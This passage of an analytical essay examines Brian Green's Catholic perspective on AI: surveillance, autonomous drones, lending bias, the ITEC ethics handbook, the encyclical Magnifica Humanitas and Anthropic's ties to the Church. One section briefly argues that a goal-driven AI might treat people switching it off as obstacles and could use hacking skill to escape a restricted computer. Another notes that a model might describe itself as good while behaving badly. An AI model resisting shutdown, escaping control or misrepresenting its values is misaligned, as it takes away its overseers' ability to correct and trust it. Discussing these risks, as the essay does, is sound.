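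He contrasts this with the *culture of encounter*, Francis's name for a way of living in which people meet one another, including the most vulnerable, as persons. For Green, this means seeing every other human being as an image of God whom God loves as much as oneself. He admits that this is very difficult and takes a constant act of will.

The contrast is useful, but Green sometimes makes it sound as though counting people is itself the mistake. His own case for preventing nuclear war depends on how many people it would kill. A hospital that counts infections also turns its patients into data, but does so for their sake. Counting becomes a mistake when the people doing it no longer care what happens to each person.

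Green is most worried about governments and companies that treat a person as a number in a system. He says they ignore the fact that the person may want something different from what the AI, or whoever controls it, wants. He points to the progress of mass surveillance in various countries, says it could spread further in the West, and asks how people will remain free.

AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the most serious AI risk Green raises, though he doesn't present it as a risk of extinction. A dictatorship that used AI to find every dissenter could last indefinitely, and if it covered the world, it would count as an existential catastrophe even without killing everyone. Green comes close to saying this in *Conversing* when he describes the Tower of Babel in Pope Leo's encyclical as a "big totalitarian hug" that people will never get out of.

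He also worries that people could lose their freedom without a dictator. In Santa Clara University's *What makes us human in the age of AI*, he says the central question of his latest co-written book is whether humans will still get to make choices or AI will make them all. This kind of loss of control doesn't require an AI with a will of its own. A bank may let software decide on loans because it is cheaper, and a court may let software advise on sentences because it is faster, until nobody at either knows how to decide without it.

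### Drones in Ukraine

When Labberton asks Green for his main concerns about AI, Green names war first. He says Ukrainians now send drones into an area with orders to "kill any human that you see", and that autonomous warfare has therefore already started. This is a much stronger claim than saying that software steers a drone towards a target a soldier has already picked, and he names no unit, drone or report to support it. He mentions videos of drones finding individual people and exploding, but the footage could look the same whether a pilot or a program chose the victim.

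He judges such weapons by *just war theory*, the Christian tradition on when and how people may fight. He says war must be a last resort, must be proportional, and must be directed only at combatants. He thinks these limits are meant to make war almost impossible if people apply them strictly enough. But there is also a duty to protect the innocent from an aggressor who won't listen to reason. He says some early Church writers had a stronger argument for defending a third party than for defending oneself, and Christians only gradually accepted self-defence.

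A drone with the orders Green describes would break the rule about combatants unless soldiers were the only people in the area. To follow the rule, it would have to recognise a farmer, a medic or a man trying to surrender, and it has no instruction to spare any of them. Green accepts that some technology makes weapons more precise, but he doesn't think precision is enough, since many combatants are conscripts who don't want to be there.

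Green finds Ukraine's position harder to judge. Russia has about four times as many people, so Ukraine can't sustain one-for-one losses, and its supporters want to give it better technology. Green says that once people ask how to kill more people faster, they have already gone very far astray. But he also believes in a duty to defend the innocent, and he doesn't say what Ukraine should do if it can't defend them without these drones.

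### What AI is good for

Green is just as specific about the benefits. He thinks AI's opportunities in medicine are very clear, because AI is good at sifting through more data than people can handle. He gives an environmental example but no medical one. Companies photograph the Earth's entire land surface every day, and he says that even every human being working together couldn't analyse all the pictures. AI can label each building, truck and aeroplane, and show where people are clearing forest in the Amazon or the Congo and where forest is growing back in China.

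A government could also use the same pictures to watch people, since a system that can spot a new logging road can spot a convoy of refugees. In the 2024 essay Green wants AI to monitor and limit unsustainable activities, and in *Conversing* he fears mass surveillance, but he doesn't say who should have access to the monitoring or what they may look for.

His third example is about hidden injustice. A professor at Santa Clara gave students a database of small-business loans, about 100,000 as Green remembers, and asked them to find the bias. They found that white applicants were 10 per cent more likely to get a loan than Black applicants, and men 10 per cent more likely than women. When the professor then told them to remove the bias, they asked what that meant.

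Suppose a bank approves 550 out of 1,000 white applicants and 500 out of 1,000 Black applicants, a gap of 10 per cent. It could approve 50 more Black applicants, which costs more and may mean accepting riskier loans. Or it could approve 525 from each group, which costs about the same as before but takes loans away from 25 white applicants. Green mentions both kinds of solution and says fairness is very difficult to define because it depends so much on context.

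Fairness could also mean treating applicants with the same income and credit history alike. The students would then need to know how much of the gap comes from differences in income and credit history, and whether those differences result from past discrimination. Green doesn't say whether they checked. He also doesn't say that they used AI, and comparing approval rates takes only simple arithmetic. AI would be more useful for finding a bias that nobody had thought to look for.

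Green doesn't expect companies to fix such problems automatically. He told Fernandez that companies don't want to destroy society, because they live in it, and that some don't want biased software. But he said "you have to actually try to do the right thing", and that companies have to do it in a way that makes money.

### Does he underrate loss of control?

Someone who fears a hostile AI could object that Green focuses on the wrong danger. In his remark to TechTarget, he assumes that an AI would need a will of its own to threaten humanity. But an AI that had only a goal and great skill at getting around obstacles could also be dangerous, because people trying to switch it off may be one of those obstacles.

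AI has also become much more capable. At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar in July 2026, Erin Dumbacher, the council's nuclear security fellow, said AI's "extraordinary power" to find cybersecurity vulnerabilities was already well known. An AI that can find such flaws has one of the skills it would need to break out of a restricted computer or into someone else's. Dumbacher also said the AI expert Miles Brundage had warned that month's assembly of Nobel laureates that speed and competition would make the loss of human control much more likely.

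Green's point that there are more chances for human misuse doesn't answer this. A thousand ways to cause a disaster, each with a one-in-a-million chance, add up to a risk of about one in a thousand, which is a tenth of the risk from a single way with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Even if misuse is more likely, it may also be easier to survive. Green also proposed in 2014 that any chance of extinction above zero is too high, and by that rule it isn't enough to say that nobody sees a clear way for it to happen.

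Green's better reply, in the same article, is that problems people ignore now can become big ones later, and that people will find big problems easier to solve if they have practised on present ones. An engineer who has learned to stop a biased product from shipping may be readier to stop a dangerous one. But practice helps only if the skills carry over, and a company can become very good at checking for bias without testing whether its system would resist being switched off.

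When the webinar's moderator asked for one or two recommendations for lawmakers, Green talked about protecting children from AI, keeping information truthful, education and international relations. He also said people would very much regret a failure of nuclear security. He didn't mention controlling AI systems themselves, though he favoured preventing disasters.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

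Other critics would say Green gives extinction too much attention. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher at Mozilla, told TechTarget in 2024 that doomerism can distract from harms people already see and make those harms easier to ignore. When McCrosky asked an AI model to judge from photographs whether people were trustworthy, its answers often showed racial bias. He also thought doomerism was self-serving, because people who build AI could use it to attract charitable money for their own work, though he believed most of them were sincere.

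McCrosky said that generative AI had reached a plateau, but progress since then has been very fast, which weakens that part of his case. The rest of his case doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. A person who loses a job to a biased hiring program suffers the same harm whether or not a later system threatens humanity.

Green says that people who work on present harms and people who work on extinction are both studying "really important social impacts of technology" and waste time fighting each other. He told the Beatrice Institute that making AI safe includes current problems, such as self-driving cars, as well as future concerns. His own examples deal more with loans, drones and surveillance than with extinction.

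But the two groups also compete for money and staff. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many will check hiring software and how many will test whether the newest models obey their operators. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, from 2025, suggests that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but should develop protections as AI approaches human intelligence. As a rough rule, the regulator would then move inspectors from hiring software to model testing as the models improve. Green's appeal for the two sides to stop fighting doesn't address how many inspectors to move.

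## What part has Green played in the Church's work on AI, and what does he say about it?

Green has co-written two books and a company handbook with support from the Vatican's culture office, and he has attended Vatican meetings on AI since at least 2019. He doesn't seem to have helped draft the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. In the interview that Comment published, he recalls that he "had no idea what was going to happen" and told himself that the encyclical couldn't really be about AI.

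### The Rome Call and the culture office

The Vatican's best-known agreement with AI companies came from a different office. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which mostly studies medical ethics, produced the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The academy signed it on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's innovation ministry. It has six principles:

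- **Transparency:** people must be able to get an explanation of what an AI system does.
- **Inclusion:** AI should serve the needs of everyone.
- **Responsibility:** the people who design and use AI must answer for it.
- **Impartiality:** they must not build in bias or act on it.
- **Reliability:** the systems must work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** the systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

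Signing the Rome Call is voluntary and creates no legal duty. At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, Green cited it as an example of the Church's dialogue with technology companies, but he didn't claim any part in it.

Green is connected to the Church's work on AI through Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop at what is now the Dicastery for Culture and Education. According to Santa Clara University, Pope Francis asked Tighe around 2018 to find out who was building AI, who was studying it and where people were thinking seriously about its ethics. Tighe visited several American Catholic universities, including Notre Dame and Santa Clara. Those visits led to the AI Research Group, a network of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists.

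Green was a keynote speaker at the Vatican's September 2019 conference on the common good in the digital age, where he met Pope Francis, according to Green's *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*. He has also joined the Minerva Dialogues, private meetings between Vatican officials and technology leaders.

In *Ethical Issues in AI and the Role of the Vatican*, an October 2019 interview from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Green says the Vatican cares about AI because AI could transform everything the Church works on, including schools and hospitals. He also thinks religious communities can offer people a purpose. He argues that many people can't say what human life is for, and that without good purposes they will take up "pathological ones". He may be right that people need good purposes, but religious movements have also supplied some of the pathological ones.

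### Two books on people and AI

The research group published *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* in December 2023 and *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. Both are free online. The 2023 book contains the passage on the technocratic paradigm that Green read to Labberton. The 2025 book is about how AI can weaken people's freedom to choose, for instance through manipulation or "nudging" (steering people without forcing them).

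Green told Santa Clara University that the industry promises to empower humanity like never before, and asked why everyone feels disempowered instead. He worries that people who believe AI is better at deciding will stop making decisions. He also said that almost no one was talking about AI's risks to human agency when the group began the book two years earlier. That is an exaggeration, since in 2022 he had listed "moral de-skilling" among the ethical problems of AI that secular thinkers already covered.

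Green wants a law that makes AI tools identify themselves, because he expects AI to become "superhumanly manipulative" at some point. The law would stop a chatbot from posing as a person, but it would do less to prevent manipulation, because people buy what they see in advertisements even when they know they are being advertised to.

### How the ITEC handbook works

The handbook is Green's most practical work with the Vatican. He wrote it with José Roger Flahaux and Ann Skeet for the Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture (ITEC), a collaboration between the Markkula Center and Tighe's office. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics (2023) announced the institute and the handbook together that June.

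In his foreword to *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies* (Flahaux, Green and Skeet, 2023), Tighe notes that technology companies already agree to a remarkable degree on values such as fairness, safety and privacy. The book tries to help companies act on these values. It gives five reasons why they fail to do so: they overlook some of the people a product affects, their leaders aren't committed, they lack the skills, they check for risks inconsistently, or they slip back into old habits. It uses Boeing and the 737 MAX as its example of a company losing a good ethical culture.

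Their method starts from one "anchoring" principle, that the company acts for the common good of humanity and the environment. Seven "guiding" principles explain what that means, and 46 "specifying" principles explain the seven. Below these come "action" principles, which tell employees what to do in a particular situation. A complete list of action principles would need a rule for every possible case, so Flahaux, Green and Skeet admit in *ITEC Principles and How to Use Them* (2023) that they can't provide one, and they leave room for human judgement.

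For example, a company whose video app people find hard to put down would start from the common good, then adopt the guiding principle of promoting human well-being and the specifying principle of doing good and avoiding harm. The matching action principle is that the company won't addict its users. One suggested way to apply it is for the app to propose a break or become "boring" after a while.

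The handbook divides this work into five stages, with someone at the company in charge of each. A senior executive, called the "technology ethics champion," leads the effort.

| Stage | Who leads | What the company does | At the video app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide | Chief executive or ethics champion | The board commits money and staff and adopts a policy | The board accepts that people may watch less |
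| 2. Take stock | Ethics champion | Surveys and interviews show how employees work now | Designers reveal that their bonuses depend on minutes watched |
| 3. Set the rules | Ethics champion | A framework sets out rules, responsibilities and measures | The rule against addiction goes into the framework |
| 4a. Change the culture | Head of human resources | Employees get training and the power to raise problems | The company stops paying bonuses for minutes watched |
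| 4b. Change the product | Head of product development | Reviewers check designs against the needs of everyone affected | Reviewers reject endless autoplay and approve the break |
| 5. Keep going | Ethics champion | Managers measure results and reassess the system every year | Managers check whether late-night viewing has fallen |

This is a sensible way to keep a principle from being ignored, but its weakness is financial. Flahaux and colleagues acknowledge that investors still judge boards mainly on profit, and assume that ethical behaviour is profitable in the long run. If the break cuts viewing by a tenth and a rival app has no break, the company may lose advertisers long before its reputation improves.

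Green acknowledged to a Council on Foreign Relations audience that some companies suppress ethical thinking, that start-ups have to survive each quarter, and that decisions often come down to "the bottom line". In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Man and AI?*, he says most technology companies know that behaving too unethically will eventually cost them money. But that deters a company only if customers find out about the harm and can go elsewhere.

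There is little evidence that companies use the handbook. Green said at the webinar that some organisations have built the center's ideas into their work, but he named none, and he was talking about its other toolkits as well. Steve Milligan, a former chief executive of Western Digital, writes in a foreword that he wishes he'd had the book when he ran the company, but he doesn't describe what happened when any company tried it.

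### "Catholic technology teaching"

Tighe presents the handbook as a guide for people of any belief, but much of it would be familiar to a Catholic. It includes the common good, human dignity, care for the vulnerable and *subsidiarity*, the idea that the people closest to a problem should decide what to do about it unless a higher authority is really needed.

This fits a thesis Green has repeated for several years. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Should Catholics use AI* quotes him as saying that Catholic social teaching is a response to the technology of the Industrial Revolution and "can be conceived as catholic technology teaching". The University of San Francisco's *Pope Leo XIV, Catholic Social Teaching, and Artificial Intelligence* announced an October 2025 talk in which he would apply the idea to university education. He told Labberton he was delighted to find that a chapter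 of *Magnifica Humanitas* treats the history of Catholic social teaching this way.

The thesis is about half right. Leo XIII named new industry and scientific discoveries among the causes of the conflict he described in *Rerum Novarum*, but he spent most of the encyclical on wages, private property, workers' associations and the errors of socialism. John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris* fits better, because nuclear weapons made its subject urgent. John Paul II's *Centesimus Annus*, written in 1991 after communism collapsed in eastern Europe, hardly fits. Still, Green's version is useful for AI, because it leads people to ask who owns the machines and whether workers share in what they produce.

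Green (2017) also argues in *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress* that the Church has become mostly optimistic about technology over two thousand years, though it doesn't have that reputation.

So he probably doesn't tell Catholics to avoid AI. He has discussed the question on two podcasts for Catholic audiences. His 2024 episode of U.S. Catholic's *Glad You Asked* covers whether AI itself is bad and whether there are ethical ways to use it, according to its description. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics says that he also discussed on *AMDG* whether and how Catholics might use AI tools. That episode must date from after Leo XIV's election in May 2025, which its description mentions. None of these descriptions gives his answer. In a quotation from Human x Machine, he expresses a view similar to that of his 2017 article, saying that because the technology can go towards good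 or evil, "we want to push this towards the good side".

In his interview with Santa Clara University, Green suggests that people who use AI should ask whether they agree with what it tells them, whether it is accurate, whether it fits with what else they know, and whether it is making them better people. The last question is the most demanding, because a student who gets a chatbot to write an essay may find it accurate and agree with all of it but learn nothing.

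He is also sympathetic to people who ask AI about religion. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Catholic AI app Promises Answers for the Faithful. Can it succeed?*, he says that it would be nice if everyone could discuss the deepest questions with another person, but that some people have had bad experiences.

### Babel or Jerusalem

When Francis died, Green feared that his work with the Vatican would disappear. Then the new pope took the name Leo and compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. Green says it is 42,000 words long and exceeded his highest expectations.

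Green explains it through its two biblical images, Babel and Jerusalem. In Genesis, the people of Babel share one language and try to build a tower to heaven. For Green, Babel represents a single, uniform system that exploits everyone in the same way and that nobody can leave. The alternative is Jerusalem, whose broken walls Nehemiah rebuilt after returning from Persia. Green says Nehemiah talked to everybody in town and they worked out together how to rebuild them. At the panel Calande reported on, he called this city "pluralistic" and "polyphonic" because everyone has a part in building it.

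The Bible supports much of this. The third chapter of Nehemiah lists priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and whole families who each repaired a stretch of wall. But Nehemiah was a governor with the Persian king's backing, and he inspected the walls secretly at night before he told anyone his plan. When three neighbouring leaders mocked the project, he told them they had no share in Jerusalem. So although the story is a good model for dividing up work, it is a poor model for deciding who gets a say, which is the harder problem with AI.

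Green says Leo starts from human dignity and builds five principles on it:

- **The common good:** what allows everyone in a society to flourish together.
- **The universal destination of goods:** God meant the earth's goods for everyone, so ownership carries duties to people who have less.
- **Subsidiarity:** local decision-making.
- **Solidarity:** Green calls this voluntary fraternity, in which people choose to treat one another as brothers.
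- **Social justice:** the institutions that make the other principles real.

These principles can conflict. If a few rich countries own the most powerful AI, the universal destination of goods suggests sharing it widely, perhaps through an international body. Subsidiarity would leave more decisions to each country or town. Green presents the principles as a coherent worldview, but he doesn't discuss how to settle such conflicts.

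Green's fellow panellists at Santa Clara stressed different problems, though they didn't openly disagree in the published highlights. Skeet thought the business world was offering a vision of AI that many people don't want. The theologian Julie Hanlon Rubio stressed Leo's worry about a "false realism" that treats war as inevitable. Ahmed Amer, a computer scientist, asked what good an engineer's education does if employers then put that engineer in a workplace with "perverse incentives". This is a fair challenge to Green, who told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that engineers often remember their ethics class decades later. Engineers who remember the class may still build what their employer rewards them for building.

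### Can we say what AI is not?

Green sees a "very great tension" between two paragraphs of the encyclical. He summarises paragraph 98 as a statement that AI is changing fast and people don't understand it very well, and paragraph 99 as a list of several things that AI is not. He says some readers think the paragraphs contradict each other and suspect that two people wrote them. But he calls the tension fruitful, because the first paragraph deals with what is changing and the second with what stays solid.

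There is no strict contradiction. A doctor can know that an illness isn't measles without knowing what it is. Whether the denials in paragraph 99 hold as AI improves depends on the reasons for them. If the reason for saying AI can't understand is that it has no living body, better software won't change that. But if the reason is that present systems make silly mistakes, the next system may prove the claim wrong.

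Green has the same difficulty. At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, he said that language models absorb human psychology and morality from their training text, yet "do not operate like humans at all". That is a confident claim about how the models work, which people understand poorly according to his own account of paragraph 98.

The webinar on the encyclical and consciousness would have been a good place to pursue this. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics listed Green as a panellist with Bill O'Neill, a Jesuit who directs its immigration ethics programme. But Raicu's account suggests the panel only touched on whether machines are conscious.

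### Does the encyclical offer enough policy?

Green says people who work on policy keep asking him whether the pope made any recommendations. In a question at the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, David Barstow of the World Council of Churches raised a similar doubt. He had asked the AI model Claude what Martin Luther would have thought of the encyclical, and he read out the answer. In it, Luther admired the document but feared that "princes and merchants may nod politely and change nothing".

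Green replies that the Church supplies the ethics and the account of what people are, and that experts in each field must turn these into laws. He also says the encyclical makes some very concrete recommendations, such as protecting children from AI. But protecting children is a goal, and a legislator would still have to decide which products to restrict, for what ages, and who pays if a company breaks the rule.

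Erin Dumbacher, the nuclear security expert on the same panel, gave examples of specific policies. She wants every nuclear power to confirm that only a human can decide to launch. She also suggested that Congress might require a president to consult its leaders before launching a first nuclear strike. Popes can be fairly specific too. Leo XIII wrote in 1891 that a wage must be enough to support a frugal worker, and he called for limits on child labour. Green's division of labour is reasonable, since a pope has no special knowledge of software and a detailed rule would soon be out of date. But the encyclical will achieve little unless other people work out the details.

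The panellists disagreed somewhat about whether that is happening. Kim Daniels, the moderator, said the encyclical had reached more people than any papal document she could remember. Michael Baggot, a priest and bioethicist, said people at leading AI companies were thinking seriously about how to apply it. Green was more guarded and said the response was "highly variable", depending on the employees and the culture of each company.

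He sounds more hopeful in *Conversing*. He says technology workers have told him they think they have been building the Tower of Babel and want to know how to join the other project. An ambassador he met at the United Nations in Geneva told him she wasn't very sympathetic to the Church but was grateful for the document. A rabbi predicted that people would divide conversations about AI into those before and after *Magnifica Humanitas*. These stories show that people are interested, but none of them involves a company that changed a product or a government that changed a law.

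### Anthropic and the Church

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the AI company with the closest ties to this work. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) describes a March meeting at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where staff explained to 15 Christian leaders how they build and train Claude and asked for advice on ethics. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What is Anthropic?* quotes the company as saying it has consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. AI and Faith lists Green among the experts at the first of these days-long meetings.

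Green, Tighe and Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest who helped found ITEC, also contributed to Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The Catholic Review says only that Tighe and Green weighed in on it. Green says the approach is close to virtue ethics. Anthropic trains the model to identify as a good decision-maker, hoping that it will then make good decisions. This might handle new situations better than a list of rules, for the same reason that ITEC gave up on listing every action principle. But a model could learn to describe itself as good without behaving well, so its developers still have to test what it does.

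Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke at the encyclical's launch in Rome. He is an atheist who leads the company's research into how AI models arrive at their outputs. Green told the National Catholic Reporter that Olah was "probably the right person" to invite from the industry. Green thought the invitation showed that the Church will talk to people with very different ideas about AI. He also praised Anthropic for refusing to let the American government use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After the Trump administration cancelled the company's Pentagon contract and stopped federal agencies from working with it, Green and 13 other Catholic scholars filed a court brief supporting the company.

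Others were more cautious. Ricky Manalo, a priest who has taken part in meetings between AI developers and Catholic organisations, warned against treating Olah's presence as a blessing on the company. The National Catholic Reporter pointed out that Anthropic hasn't signed the Rome Call and that it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had illegally downloaded books to train its models. Green noted that Anthropic hasn't ruled out autonomous weapons permanently and has said only that the technology isn't reliable enough today. That is a much weaker position than a moral objection, because it no longer applies once the technology improves.

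The National Catholic Reporter (2026), in its coverage of the launch, quotes Olah as saying that AI companies need "informed critics". Green is informed, and he says that Anthropic is by no means perfect. But he has also advised the company on its model's values and supported it in court, which is relevant when weighing his praise of it.
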